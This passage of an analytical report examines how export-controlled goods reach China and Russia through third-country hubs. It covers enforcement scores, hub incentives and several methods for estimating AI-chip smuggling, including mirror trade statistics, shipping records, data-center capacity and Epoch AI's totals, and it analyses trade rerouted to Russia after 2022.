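| United Arab Emirates | 36 | 898 | 200 | 163 | 312 |
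| Malaysia | 40 | 881 | 198 | 190 | 305 |
| Thailand | 55 | 776 | 180 | 152 | 233 |
| Türkiye | 60 | 738 | 188 | 117 | 188 |
| Hong Kong | 95 | 578 | 197 | 105 | 58 |

Legislation scores barely distinguish these places. The UAE, which had no general export-control law when Khan's network operated there, has the maximum score, and Hong Kong is one point below the United States. The differences are in enforcement, where Singapore's score is six times Hong Kong's.

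Hong Kong's scores may be unreliable because they are identical to China's in every column. Albright and colleagues mark Hong Kong as hard to rank because it depends on another state. But it has its own customs service and licensing office, so its real score could be higher or lower.

### Are the low scorers the ones that traffickers use?

Most hubs do not have weak laws, at least in the cases that become public. Countries such as Somalia, Yemen, South Sudan and Afghanistan rank lowest in the index, while Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, through which the chip smugglers allegedly worked, all rank in the top 55. Albright and colleagues keep a separate list of 58 countries that they consider a transshipment concern, with Singapore first, the UAE fourth and Malaysia fifth.

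Southeast Asia offers a closer comparison, since the countries are neighbors. According to The Diplomat's *Dual Use Traders* (2015), Malaysia and Singapore were the only two of the ten members of ASEAN, the regional bloc, with laws on trade in dual-use goods. Yet Pacific Forum, a think tank in Hawaii, reports that trade related to AI chips has surged in both countries since the American ban of 2022, and calls Malaysia a critical node for getting around it. If traffickers chose routes only for their weak laws, the chips should have gone through Cambodia, Laos or Myanmar.

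Trade volume accounts for much of why some countries become hubs. If traffickers divert 0.5 percent of the 100,000 electronics shipments a busy hub handles each year, and 5 percent of the 1,000 handled by a small country with no controls, then 500 diverted shipments leave the hub and only 50 leave the small country. An investigator who counts cases would rank the hub first, although the small country's diversion rate is ten times as high. So weak controls may well raise the chance that any one shipment is diverted, even though ranking countries by their controls is a bad way to guess where most of the diverted goods are. A proper test of the effect would require data on the share of each country's trade that traffickers divert, and nobody has that data.

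The timing of the laws also complicates the comparison. The UAE and Malaysia wrote theirs after the Khan scandal, so their high scores partly reflect their past as havens. A country that has never been caught has had less reason to improve its controls. Public cases also come from places where somebody investigates, so if a server passed through Laos unnoticed, it would not appear in any indictment.

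Hong Kong and Türkiye fit the usual explanation better than the others because both are busy hubs and both score poorly on enforcement. Albright and colleagues devote a chapter to how countries in the index trade restricted goods with Russia, where a hub's political choices matter as much as its capacity.

### Why well-regulated countries also attract diversion

A country's good reputation is useful to traffickers. A manufacturer in California has little reason to worry about an order from Singapore, but its compliance staff would look much harder at one from Yemen. Until November 2026, naming a false end user in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand also kept American licensing officers from reviewing an order for AI servers, which naming one in Iran would not have done.

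The same logic can make the supplier country itself attractive to smugglers. A sale between two American companies inside the United States is not an export and needs no export license, so the smuggler's problem starts only at the border. Alan Hsu bought his Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier, and an undercover agent watched the relabeling in New Jersey. The United States ranks second in the index and has the second-highest enforcement score of the 200. Applied Materials made $126 million of illegal shipments through its subsidiary in South Korea, which ranks 19th.

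Chips for weapons are often even easier to buy. Albright and colleagues point out that a small number of Western firms make many of the crucial components in drones, in huge quantities and for all sorts of customers, and that distributors and online retailers resell them. They conclude that countries with well-developed controls are now vulnerable too. They suggest that manufacturers rely less on distributors to sell parts known to turn up in Russian weapons, which would at least give manufacturers a chance to see who is buying.

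Strict American laws evidently did not deter the smugglers in these cases from working in New Jersey. The cases also show good enforcement, since American agents found the warehouse there, so a count of prosecutions can't measure how lax a country is.

### What the hub stands to gain or lose

Like traffickers, a hub's government makes choices, and it may conclude that strictly enforcing another country's export controls would do it more harm than good.

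Places like Singapore, Dubai and Malaysia depend heavily on trade. According to a foreign delegation that visited in 2000, Malaysia's government therefore feared that a comprehensive control system would hurt its commercial interests. Inspections delay lawful cargo too, and shippers can move to another port. Controls also require licensing officers, technical experts and laboratories. The Diplomat, which criticizes the eight ASEAN countries without dual-use laws, accepts that developing countries in particular must choose how to spend limited resources. Meanwhile, the harm from diversion mostly falls on other countries.

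Governments also object on principle. When the Security Council debated Resolution 1540 in April 2004, Malaysia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, raised concerns about the Council imposing such duties through its binding powers rather than through a treaty that states could negotiate. Developing countries can also see export controls as rules that rich states write to decide who may have advanced technology. A government can sincerely hold that view and also profit from it, so its motives are hard to judge.

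Being a US ally doesn't remove the incentive to trade with sanctioned countries. The political scientist Bryan Early studied some 60 years of American sanctions for his book *Busted Sanctions* (2015) and found that third countries undercut them through trade or through aid to the target. Some of the United States' closest allies were among the worst offenders. The UAE, for example, traded heavily with Iran while hosting American forces. Allies may do this partly because they expect the United States to forgive them, since it needs their bases and their cooperation on other matters.

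Some invented numbers show how the bargain works. Suppose that $10 billion of advanced electronics passes through a hub each year, and that $1 billion of it goes on to barred end users. The hub's economy keeps 3 cents of every dollar in port fees, wages and traders' margins, so diversion brings in $30 million. Enforcing the controls properly would stop the diversion and cost $20 million a year. The hub's own share of the harm from diversion is $5 million. By not enforcing, the hub is better off by

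30 + 20 − 5 = $45 million a year.

Now the supplier states threaten to restrict the hub's lawful trade, the other $9 billion, which earns the hub $270 million. If the hub is certain that the threat is real, the restrictions would have to remove a sixth of that trade, or $1.5 billion, to cancel the $45 million. If it thinks there is an even chance, the threat has to cover a third of the trade. If it puts the chance at one in six, even a threat to stop all lawful trade would only make it break even.

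The result depends heavily on what the hub does with the lawful goods. If they stay in the country and go into local factories and data centers, each dollar of them might support 12 cents of local income instead of 3. The lawful trade would then be worth $1.08 billion a year to the hub, and losing a little over 4 percent of it would cancel the gain from weak enforcement. A country trying to build an electronics industry should therefore be much easier to persuade to enforce controls than one that only re-exports goods. Supplier states could also pay for enforcement. In the 3-cent case, this would reduce the hub's gain to $25 million, and the loss of lawful trade needed to cancel it to about 9 percent.

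The example favors the supplier states by assuming that enforcement works. Suppose enforcement would stop only half of the diversion, and supplier states punish the hub for the rest. The hub would then pay for inspectors and still be punished, so it would have less reason to hire them. A penalty works better if it depends on what the hub does, such as whether it opens investigations and answers requests for information.

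A government also doesn't decide by national income alone. If it takes a fifth of the $30 million in taxes, it collects $6 million from diversion but would spend $20 million on enforcement, so the cost of inspectors may matter more to it than the lost trade. The rest goes to traders and freight companies, which may have influence of their own.

Malaysia eventually adopted controls. A study that drew on interviews with Malaysian officials describes the decision as puzzling, because the country had little to gain in security and potentially much to lose economically. Foreign pressure is part of the explanation, but there may be a commercial gain as well. Jingting Fan, Kyle Handley and Nuno Limão estimate in an October 2026 working paper that controlled American goods cost less to export to countries in the multilateral control regimes, according to Market Business News' *Export controls work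 differently when trading partners act together*. The difference is 15 to 29 log points, or roughly 16 to 34 percent more for countries outside the regimes. This is a model's estimate of the total burden of exporting, not a tariff, and some of it may reflect members' tendency to be American allies.

If the estimate is right, a hub that wants to import advanced technology has a self-interested reason to join an export-control regime. But a good law does not guarantee membership. Singapore, which ranks fifth in the world on the Peddling Peril Index, is still outside the Wassenaar Arrangement.

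## How can hidden re-exports be measured?

Nobody publishes statistics on diverted goods, and the people who divert them often declare them to customs as something else. Researchers therefore estimate the hidden trade from traces in other records, such as customs totals, university contracts, shipping entries and online advertisements. Estimates for AI chips that have reached China range from about $13 million to more than $10 billion. Some of that range reflects uncertainty, but much of it comes from methods that count different things.

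### Two records of the same trade

A shipment from Malaysia to China should appear in both Malaysia's export statistics and China's import statistics. Analysts call these paired figures mirror statistics and have also used them to track goods into Russia. If China records 500 servers arriving from Malaysia and Malaysia records 100 leaving for China, then either exporters misdescribed the other 400 or the two customs services count differently.

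Isabel Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, made this comparison for Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Over 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The estimate is the difference:

3.8 − 0.6 = $3.2 billion.

Comparing export and import records can measure smuggling only if traders declare the goods falsely at one end of the route and truthfully at the other. That is plausible for AI chips. In June 2026, Malaysian officers seized 72 servers, worth about $13 million, that the exporter had declared as computer components, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. If the cargo had got through, Malaysia would have recorded components leaving and China could have recorded servers arriving. The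 Chinese importer has less to hide, because selling export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) points out.

A gap can also have innocent causes. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't, but this adds a few percent at most on servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each. Traders may also raise the price, and Epoch AI estimates that smuggled hardware resells for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Even doubling Malaysia's $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion leaves a gap of $2.6 billion.

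Valuation matters more when estimating the number of chips. Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The cases that Epoch AI lists imply a manufacturer's price of roughly $18,000 to $25,000 per H100-equivalent, so $3.2 billion would buy 130,000 to 180,000 of them. If Chinese importers declared black-market prices at twice that level, the same amount would buy half as many.

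Product codes are a bigger problem. The international customs codes don't distinguish servers with restricted chips from those without, so China's $3.8 billion includes any ordinary servers that Malaysia sold it. Two customs services can also classify the same machine differently. If Malaysian officers code a partly assembled server as computer parts and Chinese officers code it as a server, a gap appears even if both reported honestly. Comparing the two countries' combined totals for computers and parts would reduce this error.

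Country-of-origin rules can create a gap too. Statisticians usually record an import as coming from the country that made the goods, but an export as going to its last known destination. Suppose a factory in Malaysia sells ten ordinary servers to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells them on to a firm in Shenzhen. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong and China records an import from Malaysia, so the mirror statistics show ten more servers arriving in China from Malaysia than Malaysia reported sending there. Malaysian factories assemble servers in large numbers, so this could explain a good part of the $3.2 billion. Malaysia's recorded server exports to Hong Kong would put an upper limit on that share.

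The same rule can hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and diverted through Kuala Lumpur should appear in China's statistics as Taiwanese, so it would add nothing to the Malaysian gap.

Other kinds of fraud can also create a gap. In 2025 China reported $112 billion more in exports to the United States than US customs reported receiving, according to Bloomberg's *The $112 Billion Gap Clouding US-China Decoupling* (2026), and one suspected cause is importers evading tariffs. Tariff evasion would not explain Malaysia's gap, where the importing side has the higher figure, because an importer who wants to pay less tax has no reason to overstate what arrives. But overstating an import bill is an old way to move money out of a country with capital controls, such as China.

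Juniewicz claims only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, which seems right. Differences in valuation are too small to explain the gap, but origin rules and product codes might explain a lot of it, and no one can identify a particular smuggled chip from the totals.

### Shipping entries and university contracts

Other researchers start from individual transactions. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Southeast Asian trade data for shipments of restricted Nvidia chips. It found 50, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

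C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records and found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. They were a small part of multimillion-dollar contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials. C4ADS reports that most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and the defense industry.

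Unlike customs totals, these records can show the chip model, the date and the parties. They can also contain odd details. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that some of the high-value entries had no weight, freight or insurance figures and gave import values in suspiciously round numbers. *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), by the open-source research group All Eyes on Wagner, reports that cargo flown to China was described as a "GeForce NVIDIA H100". No such product exists, because GeForce is Nvidia's brand for gaming cards. The group suspects that someone was disguising H100s. The description could also be a clerk's mistake, but the mention of an H100 would still need explaining.

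The main weakness of shipping records is that they don't show why goods were moved. Vietnam has chip-testing plants, so a chip can lawfully be shipped there from Taiwan and leave again. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* notes that the authorities have confirmed no comparable smuggling case for India. C4ADS classifies the shipments as diverted based on their pattern, and it may be wrong about some of them.

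Even if C4ADS is right about every entry, $13.4 million is only 0.4 percent of the $3.2 billion gap, mainly because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name. Its search misses servers that a smuggler declares as computer components, while those servers make the mirror gap larger. It would also miss many honestly described shipments, since an exporter can write "server" without listing the chips inside. The procurement search covered six months and only institutions that publish their purchases, so it would miss a private technology company buying thousands of chips. The mirror gap may also be too large because it includes lawful servers.

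The C4ADS total of $13.4 million for 50 shipments is certainly too low if the criminal charges are even partly true. The charges against Greg Lui alone cover more than $300 million of servers, about 22 times that total. The total also depends heavily on which entries happen to be available, since about two-thirds of it comes from $8.7 million of chips that one Hong Kong company handled on a single day in March 2025.

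Researchers sometimes find the hardware itself. On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said it had used serial numbers to trace a rack of 72 Nvidia chips in a Shanghai data center to a Malaysian customer, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte had shipped the rack lawfully in late 2025, under an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations. Such finds are rare in China because nobody collects hardware from its data centers the way Ukrainian soldiers collected the wreckage of Russian weapons, which taught investigators a great deal about the chips inside.

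### Chip imports and data-center space

Analysts can run the same electricity test on a whole country that US officials ran on OBON, by estimating how many megawatts its imported chips would need and comparing that with the power capacity of its data centers.

Malaysia imported $4.88 billion of Nvidia-type processors in 2024 and another $6.45 billion in the first four months of 2025, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The figures come from Taiwanese government data reported in a post on X. At the price in the Lui indictment, about $281,000 for a server with eight H100s, the combined $11.3 billion would buy about 40,000 servers, which would draw about 400 megawatts before cooling. At $25,000 per H100, which is closer to the price implied by other cases, it would buy enough servers to draw about 570 megawatts.

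Malaysia had about 1,300 megawatts of data-center capacity in mid-2025 and another 3,000 under development, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). The imports could have fitted within the 1,300 megawatts, but that figure includes buildings full of ordinary computers. If only a third of the capacity suited AI servers, about 430 megawatts, the imports would have needed all of it or more. The test therefore depends on the share of capacity suited to AI servers, which these figures don't include.

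A worse problem is that chips can enter Malaysia and lawfully leave again. TrendForce (2025) reports that Wiwynn, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has assembled server racks in the southern state of Johor since 2023, and that Super Micro's new capacity there can produce up to 5,000 racks a month. If a tenth of those 5,000 racks each held 32 H100s and went to customers abroad, they would contain 16,000 chips a month, worth $400 million, or a quarter of Malaysia's average monthly chip imports in early 2025. An analyst who assumed every imported chip stayed in Malaysia would count all of them as missing.

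Timing can also make import figures misleading. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reports that buyers rushed in early 2025 to take delivery before the AI Diffusion Rule, a planned US limit on chip sales to most countries. Some of those chips may have sat in warehouses until the buildings meant for them were finished. The figures themselves are also uncertain. For Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, Tom's Hardware gives $1.87 billion and TrendForce gives $2.4 billion, though both cite the same Taiwanese agency.

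The comparison is much stronger for a single company. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with data centers in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for, more than a third of the total. The missing chips could have been in storage, in transit, at a site Nvidia didn't visit, or in the hands of a lawful buyer. Epoch AI's estimate of how many reached China ranges from none to all of them. Singapore's government says it is still investigating the company.

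Vetting a chip's first buyer doesn't show where the chip went later, as the rack in Shanghai demonstrates. Wong Siew Hai, president of the Malaysia Semiconductor Industry Association, said in BenarNews' *Malaysia challenges US suspicions about country as hub for banned AI chips* that Nvidia sells only to approved vendors and that "Everything is accounted for". But the government seems to lack the records it would need to support his claim. After the Gigabyte disclosure, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to share the names of its Malaysian buyers so that officials could monitor where the chips ended up.

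### Nvidia's revenue in Singapore

Critics of how the controls are enforced often point to Nvidia's accounts. Singapore provided 18.14 percent of the company's revenue in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, up from 8.5 percent a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. asks Malaysia to 'monitor every shipment'*. Nvidia's revenue that year was about $130 billion, so Singapore's share was nearly $24 billion, a large sum for a small island.

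Grunewald and Fist (2025) treat this as a sign of diversion in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that Singapore and its neighbors are unlikely to have needed so many chips, since Southeast Asia produced only 300 new AI companies between 2013 and 2024, fewer than Germany. They conclude that a reasonable share of the chips was really going to China.

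But Nvidia reports this revenue by billing location, meaning where the customer receives the invoice. If an American cloud company buys servers through a Singapore subsidiary, Nvidia bills the subsidiary and the sale counts as Singaporean revenue, even if a factory in Taiwan ships the servers directly to Ohio. Officials from Singapore and Nvidia say that many customers centralize their billing in Singapore and that few physical deliveries go there, according to the Taipei Times.

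High revenue and few deliveries in Singapore, a combination some US lawmakers find suspicious in itself, could result from ordinary central billing or from a front company there that orders servers for delivery elsewhere. If smugglers were moving the hardware through Singapore's port, deliveries there should be high. The fraud charges in Singapore over false end users suggest that the front-company explanation is a real possibility. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator would need the delivery address and the real customer for each sale, which the revenue figure doesn't include. The number of AI start-ups is also a poor guide to demand, because a few large data-center owners can buy more chips than hundreds of young companies.

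### Estimating the total

Epoch AI has tried to estimate all the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025, including undetected smuggling. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and it is 90 percent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese customers use remotely in other countries. Epoch converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's, the same method used in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* A newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and an older A100 as about 0.3.

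Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. One starts with public allegations of diversion in 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) account for nearly nine-tenths of the H100-equivalent total.

Epoch AI then runs many simulations with different values for each uncertain quantity, but a simple calculation shows roughly what happens. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. Taking the middle of both ranges, and adding about 30,000 for the smaller cases, gives about 190,000. Epoch AI's typical reduction of a fifth for false or exaggerated reports brings this to about 153,000. Finally, it assumes that the public has learned of about a quarter of all diversion, so

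153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000,

which is not far from the median of 530,000 in Epoch AI's own simulation.

The last step, dividing known diversion by the share that has been detected, matters most. If the public has learned of 10 percent of diversion, the total is about 1.5 million, and if it has learned of 80 percent, the total is about 190,000. These two figures span almost all of Epoch AI's range for the diversion estimate, 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate is an informed guess, based partly on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. Epoch AI gives the upper limit for this rate as 80 percent in the main text but 60 percent in a footnote. The division also assumes that undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling. If very large schemes are easier to detect, there may be less undetected smuggling than the estimate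 implies.

The other estimate starts from sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Seventy-five vendors selling 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of both ranges, would account for 120,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumes that about 82 percent of chips go through intermediaries and that end users arrange the import of the rest, which raises the figure to about 146,000. A few very large sellers can push the total far higher. Across both years, this approach gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

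The closeness of the two estimates is less reassuring because they share some of their evidence. Several cases appear in both, and much of the information comes from the same newspaper investigations. Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging simulated results, which produced a range narrower than either original. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two estimates are wrong for different reasons, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

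Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In 2023 they had thought that even a concerted effort would have only an even chance of exceeding 12,500. Their figure looks far below Epoch AI's 660,000, but it covers one year and counts chips of all kinds equally. ChinaTalk later extended it to 2025. Epoch AI set the three side by side, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

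| | Grunewald and Fist | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2025 | | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

The gap is wider in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes smugglers handled a larger share of powerful models. The agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than it looks because Epoch AI took its 2024 vendor count and its usual range of sales per vendor from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk built on their total.

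Grunewald and Fist arrived at their vendor range partly from a July 2024 report of about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips, of whom the reporters contacted 25. They also searched three Chinese websites themselves and found 57 listings for servers and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for a server listing and 400 for a card listing, so

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips.

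Some of those listings were probably fake, and large deals would not appear on a public website, so this is at best a rough check. They also model a second route, in which smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad and divert part of what those companies buy, but give it only a 20 percent chance of having been a major route in 2024. They say they focused on how smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated the difficulties, which would make their figure too high.

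A more recent allegation could change these estimates. In November 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, alleged that a network linked to Megaspeed had helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Outlook India reported that Reuters could not verify this. If it is true, and the chips arrived by the end of 2025, updating Epoch AI's entry for Megaspeed would raise the publicly alleged total from 282,000 to as much as 410,000 H100-equivalents. The bottom of Epoch AI's range would then be too low unless many of the other allegations are false. The median might not change, because the model's estimate of undetected chips may already include the extra ones.

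## What did the rerouting of trade to Russia after 2022 show?

Trade with Russia is better documented than AI chip smuggling, which leaves so few records that estimates involve much guesswork. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and several other governments imposed sweeping export controls on Russia. China, India, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and most of Russia's neighbors in Central Asia and the Caucasus did not join them. This let researchers study what happens when most makers of advanced goods stop selling to a country but many of its other trading partners continue.

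The governments also agreed on a list of "common high priority" items. It covers 50 customs codes for goods found in Russian weapons or needed to make them, including microchips, navigation equipment, bearings and computer-controlled machine tools.

### How much of the trade came back

By 2023, the value of Russia's imports of these goods had nearly recovered to its pre-invasion level. Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues (2024), in *Using the financial system to enforce export controls*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, report that these imports fell from $1.08 billion a month before the invasion to $0.59 billion in the first months after it, then recovered to $1.06 billion. The figures come from the Kyiv School of Economics' (KSE) analysis of individual transaction records. The total for 2023 was $12.5 billion.

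The pre-invasion average may be too high a baseline. Imports climbed steeply in late 2021 and reached $1.9 billion in December, probably in part because Russian buyers were stockpiling. The 2023 monthly average was about 13 percent above the average for the first nine months of 2021, which was about $920 million.

But dollar values overstate what Russia received. Chinese exports of ball bearings to Russia rose by 76 percent in value between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13 percent, according to Bank of Finland research that Fortune (2025) reported. The price of a bearing therefore doubled:

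1.76 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 2.0.

If prices for the whole list had risen by 40 percent by 2023, Russia's spending that year would have bought only about 70 percent of the pre-invasion quantity. Results also differed between products. Astrov (2024), an economist at a Vienna research institute, estimates that Russia's 2023 supply of high-priority goods was between 60 and 170 percent of 2021 levels, and finds that Russia shifted toward lower-quality suppliers.

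The newest figures look much worse for Russia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a KSE report (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock 2026), finds that the value of Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half for an extended period. The second edition, published in July 2026 (Risinger and Hilgenstock 2026), finds that these imports have still not recovered to pre-war levels.

This seems to contradict the Bruegel paper, although KSE supplied the numbers for both. They differ mainly in their data. Russian transaction records became incomplete after 2023, so the trackers add up what Russia's trading partners report exporting to it. The countries that report supply 97 to 98 percent of Russia's imports, but their share of the high-priority goods must be smaller, because the UAE, which publishes no product-level figures, alone shipped about 4 percent of those goods in 2023. Risinger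 and colleagues acknowledge that their method undercounts, and suspect that China and Hong Kong account for much of the shortfall. The trackers are therefore better at showing a sudden change in one country's trade than how much Russia gets in total.

### What came from China and Hong Kong

Hilgenstock and colleagues grouped the high-priority imports by where the final shipment to Russia left from. The table gives each place's percentage of the total value.

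| Final shipment from | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries imposing the controls | 50.9 | 5.7 |
| Mainland China | 27.2 | 56.3 |
| Hong Kong | 14.4 | 19.3 |
| Türkiye | 0.2 | 5.7 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Others | 6.9 | 8.8 |

China and Hong Kong together accounted for three-quarters of the trade in 2023. Mainland China's share alone has since reached about 75 percent in the partner-reported data.

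Chinese firms design and make much of what China sells to Russia. Before the war, Russia bought static converters, which change electric current from one form to another, about equally from China and from the countries that later imposed controls. By 2025, China supplied 95 percent of reported exports of converters to Russia. Where Chinese firms design and make the converters, Russia has switched suppliers rather than obtained restricted goods through China.

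Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Hong Kong took over the volumes of processors and other integrated circuits that Western-aligned suppliers used to ship directly to Russia, which suggests that traders in Hong Kong are reselling the same Western products. These sales have not fully replaced the old supply. Dutch suppliers shipped Russia about $20 million a month of the most sensitive chips in 2021, and Risinger and colleagues report that Hong Kong, now the largest source, hardly makes up for those Dutch shipments alone.

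Western companies' products, including those made in other countries, made up 40 percent of the high-priority goods that Russia imported in 2023. They also made up 95 percent of the foreign parts that Ukrainian authorities had identified in Russian weapons, and American companies' products made up 72 percent. Hilgenstock and colleagues suggest that Russia may be unable to replace Western parts, or may not have needed to because it could still buy them. Some of the parts found in weapons may also have been in Russian warehouses since before the invasion.

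### Goods that never reached Kyrgyzstan

Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are in a customs union with Russia. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024), three economists connected with the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, measured how much European trade went through these countries. Their paper, *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions*, used monthly exports in more than 5,000 product categories from 2017 to 2023.

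The study made three comparisons at once: exports to these three countries against exports to the rest of the world, the months before the sanctions against the months after, and sanctioned goods against other goods. Economic growth in Kazakhstan, for example, should have raised its imports of unsanctioned goods as well. But EU and British exports of sanctioned goods to the three countries rose by 25 to 45 percent more than exports of other goods. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

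However, exports of sanctioned goods from the EU, Britain and the United States to the three countries were only about $5 billion above normal in March to December of 2022 and 2023 combined, less than a tenth of the fall in direct EU and British exports to Russia. The study counts all sanctioned goods, including luxury goods, so its result does not conflict with Bruegel's finding that trade in battlefield goods recovered. That recovery came mostly through China and Hong Kong.

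The average also covers large differences between products. Direct exports of large-engine cars to Russia fell by $606 million, while exports to the three countries rose by $274 million, or 45 percent of the loss. The figure was about 60 percent for porcelain tableware, well over 100 percent for laptops, and above 50 percent for more than 450 product lines.

About half of the extra trade seems never to have arrived in the country named on the export papers. European goods bound for Kyrgyzstan often travel overland through Russia. A truckload of engine parts can leave Germany with papers naming Kyrgyzstan as its destination and stop in Russia, so it appears in German statistics but not in Kyrgyz ones. From 2017 to 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded between 89 and 110 percent of the vehicle parts that the EU and Britain reported sending them, but in 2022 they recorded 30 percent.

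Mirror statistics can reveal this diversion only after the goods have gone. In February 2023 the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia, and in June it extended the ban to many industrial goods. The share of dual-use goods that went missing then fell relative to the share for other goods, but the practice continued. Very little went missing on the way to neutral neighbors outside the customs union, probably because officials record goods leaving the union.

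Türkiye and the UAE are harder to judge. Both import so many of the high-priority goods from Western countries that Risinger and Hilgenstock do not think an increase in these imports can be traced to evasion. Chupilkin and colleagues found that Turkish exports of sanctioned goods to Russia rose more than exports of other goods, as one would expect if Turkish traders were filling the gap with products made in Türkiye or elsewhere.

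Smaller routes can also open and close quickly. Malaysia's exports to Russia of bearings, optical parts and similar goods peaked at $20 million in August 2024 and were below $1 million a month for most of 2025. Thailand's exports of high-priority goods reached a record $32 million in February 2025, the last month for which it had published figures.

Export-control scores would have done little to predict these routes. In *A Strategic Challenge*, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2023) looked up the 2021/2022 Peddling Peril Index scores of 31 countries involved in supplying Russia, from makers of parts to sellers of weapons. As a group, these countries averaged 728 out of 1,300 points and beat the world average in every category. The 17 countries that BIS had named as common transshipment points also beat the world average in every category.

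Several of those 17, including China, India, Türkiye and Armenia, had relatively good legislation scores but less than half the available points for enforcement. This fits the pattern among hubs elsewhere. But Albright and colleagues chose the countries because of their known role in rerouting, so the scores can't show whether weak enforcement made a country more likely to be used. They also list Kyrgyzstan as a problem country because it had not adjusted its controls to make up for its open border with Russia.

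### What Russia pays

In 2025 Russia paid Chinese suppliers about 300 percent more for high-priority goods than China's other customers paid. Yet for most of the war, its overall premium across all suppliers was below 50 percent, even though most of the goods came from China.

Risinger and Hilgenstock explain that the two figures use different benchmarks. Suppose importers worldwide pay an average of $100 for a bearing, while China's customers outside Russia pay $35 because Chinese bearings are cheaper. If Russia pays a Chinese supplier $140, it pays 300 percent more than China's other customers but only 40 percent more than the world average.

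Sanctions explain only part of the 300 percent premium. Russia already paid China more than other buyers did in 2021, perhaps because it ordered better products or smaller quantities. But the premium doubled in 2023, as Russia came to depend on Chinese suppliers. This dependence is clearest in machine tools, the only category in which Russia has raised its imports since the controls began. The premium on them settled near 300 percent in 2025 because Russia has almost nowhere else to buy them.

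Most of the markup on goods passing through Central Asia and the Caucasus was added when they were re-exported to Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that after the sanctions, the average price of EU exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by about 3 percent beyond what other trends would predict, while the price of those countries' exports to Russia rose by about 70 percent. Some of this reflects a change in the mix of goods, but a European manufacturer looking only at its own invoices would have seen almost nothing unusual.

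### The threat to foreign banks

A trader in a third country may not care about American law, but its bank usually does, because banks generally need an account at an American bank, known as a correspondent account, to make payments in dollars. In December 2023 President Biden signed an order allowing the US Treasury to cut off foreign banks that handled significant transactions for Russia's military industry. This is a secondary sanction, a penalty on someone in a third country for dealing with a sanctioned party.

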